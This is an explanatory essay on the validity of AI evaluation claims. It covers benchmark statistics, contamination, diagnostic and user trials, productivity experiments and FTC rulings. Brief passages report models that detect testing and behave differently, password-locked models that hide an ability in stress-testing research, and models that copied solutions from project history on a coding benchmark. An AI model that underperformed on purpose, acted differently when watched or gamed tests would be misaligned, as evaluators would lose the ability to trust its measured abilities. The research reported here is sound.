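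The developer of the discharge-letter product could face the same ambiguity. If the product explains new drugs badly, the model may lack medical knowledge or be unable to write plainly. The developer can find out which by testing each skill separately, for example by supplying the medical facts and asking only for a plain version. Jo and Wilson, who do not name one correct theory, ask evaluators to state what a higher score means, which conditions they held fixed, and whether the conclusion holds under another plausible theory.

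### Predicting results on new items

A hospital wants to know how well the product will summarise next week's letters, and an average score from last month's test is a poor guide if next week's letters are harder. An evaluator can adjust for difficulty using item response theory, but this normally requires estimating each item's difficulty from how other test-takers did on it, which isn't possible for letters that nobody has summarised yet.

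The demand scales of Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem because a rater assigns the levels by reading the item. The researchers used these levels and a model's past results to predict whether the model would succeed on individual new items. Their predictions were better than those from methods that learned directly from the text of the items, especially for unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks.

A developer could use similar scales to estimate in advance which letters need a human reviewer, such as those that combine many drugs with several diseases. The developer would first have to check that the ratings predict failures on real discharge letters, since a scale that works for science questions may not measure what makes a letter hard.

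### How many letters are enough

A test on a sample of letters gives only an estimate of the true success rate. If a system succeeds on a proportion *p* of *n* independently drawn letters, an approximate 95% confidence interval is:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

In the invented test of the discharge-letter model, the checklist set-up succeeded on 184 of 200 letters, or 92%. The margin is 1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08/200), or about 3.8 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 88% to 96%. Halving the margin would take four times as many letters. The model met the developer's 90% standard on these letters, but the developer cannot yet be confident that its true rate is above 90%. Showing that would take about 700 letters with the same success rate.

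The margin of error matters just as much when a hospital compares products. Suppose two products score 92% and 89% on separate samples of 200 letters each. The margin of error on the difference is nearly 6 points, so the 3-point lead may be due to chance. Testing both products on the same letters usually gives a more precise comparison, because neither can benefit from an easier sample.

The formula breaks down when a test finds no failures, since it gives a margin of zero. This case is important for rare, serious errors, such as telling a patient to continue a drug that the doctor has stopped. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

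(1 − *f*)^*n* = 0.05, so *f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 200 letters without such an error, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1.5%. At that rate, a hospital that discharges 10,000 patients a year could send out up to 150 dangerous letters. To show a rate below one in 1,000, the developer would need about 3,000 letters without such an error. A single good letter, like the one the employee tried, rules out only failure rates above 95%.

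Running the same 200 letters five times gives less information than running 1,000 different letters, because a model that gets a letter wrong once will probably get it wrong again. Jo and Wilson deal with this by treating all the rewordings of a question as one cluster. Both calculations cover only random variation in the sample. A large sample doesn't help if the letters come from the wrong wards or the scoring sheet misses appointments.

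### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam for US lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. The exam combines multiple-choice questions with essays and practical writing tasks. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400.

In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez re-examined the claim that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on the bar exam. That figure roughly matched results from the February sitting in Illinois, when many candidates are retaking the exam after failing in July. Among candidates at a July sitting, the same score fell below the 69th percentile. Martínez estimated that it was at about the 62nd percentile among first-time test takers and the 48th among those who passed. On the essays alone, GPT-4 was at about the 15th percentile of those who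 passed.

GPT-4's score was 298 in all of these comparisons, and only the group of test-takers it was compared with changed. The claim that it passed is better supported than the claim that it scored in the top 10%, since 298 is above the pass mark in the states that use the exam. However, Martínez questioned how the essays were graded.

GPT-4's bar exam score does not show that it could do a lawyer's work. People who pass the exam also have years of legal training, which the model lacks. A developer would need separate evidence that the score predicts how well the model drafts a contract, and would need the same evidence for a newer model with a higher score.

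### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI previewed o3, a model that works through problems at length before answering. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, as saying that other available systems solved less than 2% of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. He said o3 could get "over 25%" in "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a great deal of computing time for each problem.

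OpenAI reported that o3 solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI found that the released model solved about 10%. If OpenAI's figure came from the earlier version of the benchmark, which had 180 problems, its 95% interval is roughly 19% to 31%. Epoch used a later version with 290 problems, which gives an interval of about 7% to 13%. The intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

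Several differences could explain why OpenAI claimed a score of 25% for o3 while an independent test found about 10%. The version OpenAI tested in December used more computing power than the one it released, which OpenAI said it had tuned for speed, according to Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*. The problems and the testing software also differed.

The December claim was about what o3 could do under the best conditions, and Chen mentioned the computing settings. OpenAI had also published a lower score, which matched Epoch's later result. But people who remembered only "25%" would have expected too much from the released model. A developer can prevent this by retesting the product in the form customers will get and reporting that score first.

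Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 of the problems and had access to the problems and solutions, except for a set that Epoch held back. This access does not show that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers, but it means outsiders would find a result on problems OpenAI had never seen more convincing.

### Llama 4 on a public leaderboard

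When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it reported a score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score put Maverick in second place.

The version on the leaderboard was an "experimental" one that Meta had optimised for conversation, not the one people could download. Meta disclosed this in its announcement, but a reader could easily miss it. The released model ranked about 32nd after LMArena added it. LMArena changed its policies and said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the tested model to suit human preferences.

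The result was evidence that voters liked the experimental version's answers, but readers of the announcement could reasonably take it as evidence about the model they were about to download. The votes also have limited validity as a measure of anything beyond preference, since people may vote for a friendly, confident answer without checking whether it is true. A patient might prefer a cheerful summary that leaves out the bad news.

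*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. Choosing the highest-scoring of many versions inflates the score even if nobody is dishonest. If 27 versions are equally good and their scores have random error of the same size, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors above the true value. The developer can correct for this by measuring the chosen version again with new votes.

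### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source projects. For each problem, a model receives the project's code and a description of a bug, which it must fix. It passes if its fix satisfies automatic tests that it cannot see. OpenAI published the benchmark in 2024, after experienced engineers had filtered out unsuitable problems from an older version. AI developers widely reported their models' scores on it.

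On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

In one coding benchmark, many tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of 138 problems that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In one case, the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a programmer who fixed the bug correctly but chose another name would fail.

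About 82 of the benchmark's problems, or 16%, are faulty. If nobody could pass them by skill alone, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best published score had reached 80.9%, so the benchmark left little room to tell strong models apart.

The second reason is contamination, which means that a model was trained on the test items or their solutions. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions, and in some cases the exact code. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning referred to a detail from the project's later release notes that was not in the problem description.

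Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, but the two errors may not cancel out. A rising score could mean that models were getting better at programming or that their training data contained more of the answers.

The software around the model also affects the score. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the tools, test environments and token limits it used to run the benchmark, and its *SWE-bench Verified* reports that performance improved significantly as a result. A developer comparing its score with a competitor's therefore has to check that both come from similar set-ups.

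OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's problems are broken. Some tests were too strict, while others were so shallow that an incomplete repair could pass. In the online discussion of the post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, someone who had audited the whole benchmark put the share of unsolvable problems at 15–24%.

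The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already removed SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June because some models had copied the solution from the project's change history instead of working it out.

The developer of the discharge-letter product can guard against these problems with fairly little effort. It can keep its test letters and reference summaries off the internet and prevent the product from looking up the answers during the test. Clinicians should read the summaries that fail, in case the scoring sheet rejects good ones. They should also read a sample of those that pass, because checking only failures is unlikely to reveal tests that are too easy to pass. OpenAI's first audit of SWE-bench Verified had this limitation because it covered only problems that o3 had trouble with.

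## What controlled experiments show about a task

A benchmark score measures how one system did under one set of conditions. A hospital can't use it to work out how much the prompt contributed, whether a doctor would have done better, or how patients would fare using the product. Researchers study these questions with controlled experiments, in which they change one thing, keep everything else as similar as they can, and compare the results.

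### Changing the set-up around the same model

In an elicitation experiment, researchers test the same model with different instructions, tools or further training. The invented test of the discharge-letter model was a loose version of this. Its developer changed the prompt and the quality of the text at the same time, so could not tell which change made the difference.

Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft AI ran a more careful comparison in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). They had models diagnose 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* by asking questions and ordering tests. They ran each model first with a short, plain prompt and then inside the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), software that makes one model play a panel of five doctors. One doctor keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, another chooses tests, a third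 looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth watches the costs, and the fifth checks for mistakes.

MAI-DxO raised the models' accuracy by 11 percentage points on average, and weaker models gained the most. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model with the plain prompt, gained much less:

| Set-up for o3 | Correct diagnoses | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
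| One panel | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| One panel with a budget | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| Several panels, with another choosing the best answer | 85.5% | $7,184 |

A single panel solved only about ten more cases than the plain prompt, which could be chance. Several panels made a clearer difference, reducing wrong diagnoses from about 65 to 44. But the single panel cut the estimated cost of visits and tests by about 40%, which a developer who measured only accuracy would have missed.

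These gains were smaller than the difference between models. With the same plain prompt, OpenAI's older GPT-4o solved 49.3% of the cases, almost 30 percentage points below o3.

Nori and colleagues wanted to avoid choosing a design that merely suited the test cases, so they hid the 56 newest cases from the development team until the design was final. MAI-DxO did about as well on the hidden cases as on the others. Most of the hidden cases also appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the result.

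Further training can reveal abilities that prompting does not. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to do a task badly unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Training on a few good demonstrations was often enough. Rewarding the model for correct answers, without any demonstrations, was less reliable, especially if the model almost never succeeded at first.

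### What a claim of inability needs

These results show why a failed test is weak evidence that a model cannot do a task. Suppose 5% of the prompts a skilled person might write would work. If a tester tries ten of these prompts at random, there is about a 60% chance that all ten will fail.

Before claiming that a model can't perform a task, a developer has to state the limits of the claim, such as which tools the model had, how much computing time it used and whether anyone trained it further. Some limits are unrealistic. For example, a claim about what users can do with an open-weight model can't exclude further training, because anyone can train such a model.

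Within those limits, the developer should work at least as hard as the people the claim is about. A few days of prompt-writing may be enough to support a claim about what nurses will manage to do with the model. To support a claim that a model cannot help attackers, the testers need expertise and time comparable to a determined attacker's.

The developer also has to look at how the model failed. A refusal or an answer in the wrong format is little evidence of whether the model could have done the task. A model that completed nine of ten steps may need only slightly better tools to finish.

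Finally, the developer should check that the test could have detected the ability. One way is to run the test on a system known to have the ability. Another is to use password-locked models. Researchers know that these models have the ability, so an elicitation method that fails to find it is evidently too weak.

The developer of the discharge-letter model could try prompts written by a Swahili-speaking clinician, a translation tool and some further training before telling hospitals that the model cannot summarise letters in Swahili. If these methods all failed, the developer could say that they had not produced acceptable summaries. This is more useful to hospitals than "cannot", because they can see what remains to be tried.

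Some models detect when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result, so any test result, pass or fail, is weaker evidence of how they will perform in ordinary use.

### Comparing a system with doctors

A developer can judge an AI's score by testing professionals on the same cases. An accuracy of 80% would be poor if the cases were easy but remarkable if they were very hard.

Microsoft published such a comparison in *Science* on 22 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the main results:

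| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians with references | Physicians without references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 complex journal cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The earlier paper by Nori and colleagues describes how the simulation works. Each case begins with two or three sentences about the patient. In one, a 29-year-old woman has a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, and antibiotics have not helped. The doctor or AI system then asks questions and orders tests. A second language model, the "gatekeeper", has the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. If someone orders a test that the real doctors never did, the gatekeeper generates a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the test does not lead to the diagnosis.

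A third model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and scores it from 1 to 5. A diagnosis that scores at least 4 counts as correct, meaning that the patient's treatment would stay largely the same.

The researchers checked both of these models. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's answers and flagged eight as possible problems, none of which revealed the diagnosis. Microsoft's physicians also graded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the automatic grader on five, usually because it had been too strict. Errors by the gatekeeper or the grader are therefore unlikely to explain such a large lead.

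The choice of comparison matters more. For the 2025 paper, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 generalist physicians in the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. The physicians solved 19.9% of the cases they attempted, and the best of them solved 41%. The researchers forbade them to look anything up, because they could have found the published cases online. This sensible precaution also took away something doctors normally use.

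In the *Science* results, access to textbooks and online references raised the physicians' score on the complex cases from 22% to 36%. MAI-DxO was nearly four times as accurate as physicians without these references and about 2.3 times as accurate as physicians with them. A developer can exaggerate its product's lead by giving the AI system the best conditions and the professionals poor ones, so it should report the conditions for both.

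The physicians were also generalists working alone, and Nori and colleagues acknowledge that such doctors might refer complex cases to specialists. The results support the claim that MAI-DxO beats individual generalists at diagnosing these simulated cases. They do not show that it beats a hospital team, since no team took part. The title of Microsoft AI's announcement of the results, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), suggests much more than the results support.

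### What the simulated cases leave out

The simulation is more realistic than a multiple-choice exam. Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, explained the problem with such exams to Reuters: "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary" (Lapid, 2026, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*).

Even so, each simulated case starts with a short prewritten summary, and the gatekeeper answers in clinical language. A real patient may forget a symptom or describe it badly. A doctor also has to examine the patient, notice that something looks wrong and decide how far to trust an unclear scan, whereas the simulation supplies the findings once the system asks for them.

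None of the 304 journal cases involved a healthy patient or a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms. In a hypothetical clinic with 1,000 patients, ten have a serious disease. A system that detects 83% of them would find about eight. If it also wrongly diagnosed a serious disease in 5% of the other 990, it would raise about 50 false alarms, so roughly six out of seven alarms would be false. The real false-alarm rate could be much higher or lower than 5%, and it cannot be estimated from the journal cases.

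The emergency department cases are closer to ordinary practice, and MAI-DxO's lead on them was smaller, at 33 points instead of 47. But success in both sets means naming the right disease. EconoTimes notes that the simulation did not establish treatment quality or patient outcomes.

Naming the disease is only one part of diagnosis. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study led by Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School, in which leading models identified final diagnoses accurately but did worse at listing the conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms. Doctors use this list to decide what to test for, so a developer needs separate evidence before claiming that its product can help at that stage.

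Researchers can get closer to practice by using real records. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026) reports on one such study, by researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They gave an OpenAI reasoning model the records of patients already treated in the hospital's emergency department and graded its diagnoses at three points in each patient's care. At triage, when staff know least about a patient, the model gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of 76 cases. The better of two physicians did so in 55.3%.

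These records were messier than journal cases, but hospital staff had still examined the patients and written the records. Microsoft plans a study at the same hospital in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO. Researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who see the patients independently.

### When the public uses a model

In all of these comparisons, no patient or doctor typed the prompts. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a team led by the University of Oxford tested what happens when members of the public use a model themselves.

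The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in Britain and gave them medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to say which conditions might be responsible and what to do, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

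| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | at most 34.5% | at most 44.2% |

People in the control group, who had no language model, named a relevant condition 47% of the time. People with a language model did so less often, and they were no better than the control group at choosing what to do.

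The conversations suggest two reasons. First, many participants left out important details. One described severe stomach pains after a takeaway without saying exactly where the pain was or how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, but the case was gallstones. Participants also failed to pass on good suggestions. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, far more often than its users named one in their final answers.

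A simple formula separates the two losses. If *s* is the share of conversations in which the model mentions a relevant condition, *t* the chance that the user then names one, and *u* the chance that a user names one without such help, the users' success rate is:

P = *s* × *t* + (1 − *s*) × *u*

Since *s* is 0.657 and P is at most 0.345, *t* cannot be higher than about 0.53, whatever the value of *u*. So when GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition, users made use of it at most about half the time. Better medical knowledge would not have solved this problem, but shorter or clearer answers might have.

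Small differences in what people typed could also change the model's replies. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

The Oxford team also had another language model play the patient, as a developer might do to avoid the expense of recruiting people. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants, so a test with simulated users would have made the models look much more helpful than they were.

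All three models date from 2024. On Microsoft's diagnostic cases, o3 did far better than GPT-4o, and newer models may also be better at asking for details that people leave out. But the Oxford models could already name a relevant condition almost every time, so higher scores from a model working alone are not evidence that its users will do better. A developer needs a new trial with users to show that they do.

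Even trained users can rely too much on a model. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes a trial in which 46 physicians each answered 16 questions about skin conditions with a model's help. The researchers did not tell them that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. The physicians became more accurate overall, but they also relied on the model when it misled them.

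Both effects can occur together because the model was usually right. It had correctly answered 86.4% of the questions in the pool from which the researchers drew their sample. A doctor who is right less often than that will gain on average by following the model, but will also make some mistakes they would have avoided alone. If a developer plans to have a nurse check each discharge summary, the developer should find out how many faulty summaries nurses catch.

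### Felt and measured speed in programming

Programmers can often check a model's output by running it, so they might benefit from AI more reliably. Earlier experiments generally found that AI tools made programmers faster, though often on artificial tasks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested whether this held for real work in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025).

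Sixteen experienced programmers supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. If the programmers had chosen, they would probably have used AI on the tasks that suited it, and the two groups of tasks would not have been comparable.

The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed that it had cut it by 20%. For a task that takes an hour without AI, the figures are:

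| Measure | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| What programmers expected | 46 minutes |
| What they believed afterwards | 48 minutes |
| What METR measured | 71 minutes |

A developer who relied on these users' impressions would have advertised that the tools saved time, when they slowed the users down. People's reports are good evidence of whether they like a product or find the work easier, but not of how long the work takes. The National Advertising Division, a US industry body that reviews advertising, drew a similar distinction in a decision about Microsoft's Copilot.

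The slowdown applies to a narrow setting. The programmers knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to contribute, and they used models from the first half of 2025. Dubach, in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*, reports a confidence interval of 2% to 39% more time, so the true effect could have been very small.

METR began a second experiment later in 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) estimated that with AI, programmers who had also taken part in the first trial now needed 18% less time (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and new recruits needed 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no change, although METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by then.

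The experiment may have underestimated the benefit because it left out some programmers and tasks. Bowley (2026) explains in *METR’s developer productivity research* that programmers had come to depend on AI so much that they would not work without it, as the comparison tasks required. In a hypothetical example, AI saves 5% of the time on half of all tasks and 40% on the other half, for an average of 22.5%. If programmers withhold three-quarters of the tasks in the second half to avoid having to do them without AI, the experiment will find an average saving of only 12%.

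*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) provides some support for this explanation. In this reanalysis, the overall speed-up was 6%, with an estimated 12% on tasks where programmers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the others. If programmers tended to withhold tasks where they expected large savings, the true average would be higher than 6%, although the measured benefit was modest even on those tasks.

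In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, programmers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The original trial, whose period included March 2025, found a slowdown. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, since the survey asked different people about value instead of time. Still, METR has some doubts about the size of the estimates. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group it examined, perhaps because they remembered the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed.

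### Which claims the experiments support

A developer has to choose an experiment that matches the claim it wants to make. The table covers the six meanings of "it can" one by one.

| Claim | Elicitation experiment | Comparison with professionals | Trial with users |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has done the task once | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the user and model together |
| It can do it under the best conditions | Yes, for the best set-up tried | Only if the researchers also worked to find a good set-up | No, unless the users are experts with that set-up |
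| It does it reliably | Only with repeated runs on representative cases | The same, with the professionals' score as a yardstick | Only for users and cases like those in the trial |
| It does it for ordinary users | No | No | Yes, for the product and kind of user in the trial |
| It is fit to be relied on | No | In part, if the comparison also covers the harm that errors cause | In part, if researchers measure harm and follow the real plan of use |
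| It cannot do it | Yes, within stated limits and after a serious effort | No | No, since better users or prompts might succeed |

The developer of the discharge-letter product wants to claim that the product helps ordinary patients, so it needs to run a trial with them. It could randomly assign patients to receive either the standard letter or the letter with a summary, then ask everyone a week later which drugs they are taking and when their next appointment is. Pharmacists could separately score the summaries for accuracy. If the summaries are accurate but patients still take the wrong drugs, the developer will know to change how the product presents the information.

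The trial would be too small to rule out rare, dangerous omissions, so the developer would also need pharmacists to check many more summaries. The developer could measure how often nurses correct errors by running a rehearsal with invented patients and inserting errors into some of the summaries.

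## Claims that were challenged and corrected

In the United States, the developer of the discharge-letter product can break the law by advertising it before running the trial, even if the trial goes well.

### The reasonable-basis rule

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency that regulates unfair or deceptive advertising. In 1972, in a case against the drug company Pfizer, it decided that a company needs a "reasonable basis" before it makes a factual claim about its product. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* quotes the FTC's warning that an unsupported claim would be unlawful "[w]hether or not the claim [was] true". According to BBB National Programs' *Pivotal Moments for Ad Law in the 70s* (2021), the FTC reasoned that buyers should not have to take "an economic gamble" to find out whether a product works.

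The FTC (1984) set out the rule more fully in a policy statement. People who read an objective claim assume the company has grounds for it, and they would be less likely to rely on the claim if they knew the company had none. A company without grounds therefore misleads its customers about the evidence, even if the product turns out to work. The rule also covers claims that an advertisement only implies, if that interpretation is reasonable.

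A company that mentions evidence in an advertisement, with a phrase such as "tests prove", must have at least that much evidence. If the advertisement doesn't mention evidence, the FTC considers six factors: the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and the amount of evidence that experts consider reasonable. For the discharge letters, a false claim could lead a patient to keep taking a drug that the doctor has stopped. Paying pharmacists to score 200 summaries costs little compared with that harm, so the developer would struggle to argue that the evidence was too expensive.

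Condition C of the ICE theory also concerns the speaker's grounds for a claim. Unlike Condition C, the FTC's rule requires more evidence when more depends on the claim.

If a company gathers evidence after making a claim, the FTC may consider it when deciding whether to bring a case, how good the earlier evidence was, or how broad an order to impose. But that evidence does not excuse the company for having made the claim without a reasonable basis.

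For claims about health and safety, and many claims that a product works, the FTC asks for "competent and reliable scientific evidence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2011) explains. Its recent orders against AI companies use the shorter phrase "competent and reliable evidence". The order in *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* defines this as tests, studies or other evidence based on the expertise of professionals in the relevant area. Qualified people must have conducted and evaluated the work objectively, using methods that the profession generally accepts as giving accurate results. The evidence must also be sufficient in light of everything else that is known, so a company can't cite a favorable test and ignore unfavorable ones.

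This definition is harder to apply to AI than to, say, sunscreen, because researchers still disagree about how to evaluate general-purpose models. The developer of the discharge-letter product can partly avoid this problem by relying on the standards of pharmacists, who already know how to check whether a medication list is correct.

### Workado's AI detector

Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, sold a tool that marks which sentences in a text an AI probably wrote. It advertised the tool as 98.3% accurate on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and other systems. It also said it had trained the tool on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

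The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, describes the evidence behind these claims. Students in Norway, not Workado, had built and trained the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and tested it on academic text, other text and a mixture of the two. Workado based its advertised figure on the academic results and ran no tests on marketing copy and other plain writing, which made up most of what its customers submitted.

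On non-academic text, the students' best result was 74.5% accuracy, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. In announcing the case, the FTC gave 53% as the tool's accuracy and quoted an official who said it did "no better than a coin toss". This confuses two measures. Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts on all texts, whereas the 53.2% covers only texts that an AI wrote. Suppose both figures came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts. If *x* is the share of human texts that the model classified correctly, then:

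(53.2% + *x*) / 2 = 74.5%, so *x* = 95.8%

A coin toss would label half of all human-written texts as AI-generated, while this model would label about 4% that way. The complaint is more precise than the announcement because it limits the coin-toss comparison to AI-written text. Workado's claim was still far from true, and the model would wrongly flag about 42 of every 1,000 essays that students wrote themselves.

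Workado did have a test result, and the test seems to have been sound. The students had also published the less flattering figures. But Workado wrongly applied a result for one kind of text to another kind. The discharge-letter developer would make the same mistake if it tested letters from a heart clinic and advertised to maternity wards.

The FTC approved a final order on 28 August 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2025). Workado may not claim that its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. It must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and report on its compliance. The proposed terms in the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) require the evidence to be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". Timeliness matters because testing a detector on text from a 2023 chatbot may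 not show how well it detects text from a 2026 one. The terms also require Workado to post a description of its evidence on the product's web pages within a day of making a claim.

### DoNotPay's robot lawyer

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". It said its chatbot could write "ironclad" demand letters, draw up contracts and prepare cases for small claims court. Its website quoted the *Los Angeles Times* as saying that the robot lawyer's abilities were astonishingly similar to those of human lawyers. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, the quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece on the newspaper's website for young writers.

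The FTC alleged that DoNotPay never tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer. It also alleged that employees had not checked the quality and accuracy of the documents and advice that most of these features produced, and that the company had no attorneys, on staff or from outside, to do so.

DoNotPay's product used several technologies, including a connection to ChatGPT. But a good bar exam score for ChatGPT would not have supported the company's claim, because the product gave the model so little information. Somebody who wanted to sue for assault had to describe the incident in a "short phrase". Whatever else they typed at the end of the chat, they got the same irrelevant reply. The product then generated a half-page letter containing that phrase, a demand for money and a warning. A human lawyer would have asked when the assault happened, partly because a claim can expire.

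The complaint distinguishes untested claims from false ones. It describes the comparison with a human lawyer as "false or misleading" or unsubstantiated, so the FTC did not have to prove that the letters were bad. It describes other claims as false, such as DoNotPay's claim that it could check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address.

DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC (2025) finalised the order in January 2025, requiring the company to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. DoNotPay may not advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has sufficient evidence. For five years after it last makes a claim covered by the order, it must also keep any test, study or complaint that contradicts the claim, which will make it harder to report only favourable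 results.

The FTC did not object to cheap legal help from AI. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2024), joined by the FTC's then chair, Lina Khan, wrote that the settlement did not suggest that people should use expensive professionals. Because DoNotPay called its product a lawyer, it had to show that the product matched one. If it had made a smaller claim, such as that it helped people fill in standard letters, it would have needed evidence only that the letters were suitable for that purpose.

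### Microsoft's Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant in Word, PowerPoint and other Microsoft programs. *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) is the National Advertising Division's decision in a review that it opened on its own initiative and closed in May 2025. The division is an industry body that cannot impose fines, but it judges evidence by the same six factors as the FTC.

Microsoft had advertised that Copilot could summarise large amounts of data, draft new content and rewrite existing text. It submitted demonstrations of Copilot doing these things, and the division found them sufficient. This is a modest standard, since a demonstration shows only that a product has a feature. The decision does not discuss how often the summaries were accurate, and the division apparently took "can summarise" to mean that Copilot offers summaries. A hospital told that a product "can summarise"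 discharge letters would reasonably expect much more, and the developer would have to support that interpretation too.

The division also found that the advertisements implied that Copilot worked with files of any length. Microsoft's support pages gave limits of 80,000 words for summarising and 3,000 words for rewriting. Microsoft replied that these limits made little difference, and submitted customer feedback and records of failed or shortened responses from a typical working week. Very few people had run into the limits, so the division did not ask for a change. The records are good evidence about existing users, although they omit people who knew about the limits and never tried a longer file.

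The division was less satisfied with the claim that Copilot worked "seamlessly" across a user's data. Copilot's chat window, then called Business Chat, could produce only text. The version of Copilot built into PowerPoint could make slides directly, but someone who asked Business Chat for a presentation had to copy the text into PowerPoint. Because Microsoft called both Copilot, customers would not necessarily understand the difference. The division recommended that Microsoft clearly disclose any important limitations.

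Microsoft had also advertised that the share of users who "say they are more productive" was 67% over six weeks, 70% over ten and 75% over a longer period. These figures came from a survey of 885 Copilot users at businesses, who rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale. The claim accurately reported what people had said. The division nevertheless found that the survey did not fit it, for two reasons:

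- The percentages and periods gave the impression of a measured result, and the word "say" was not enough to correct it.
- People know that Copilot is supposed to make them more productive, so their expectations may have influenced their answers.

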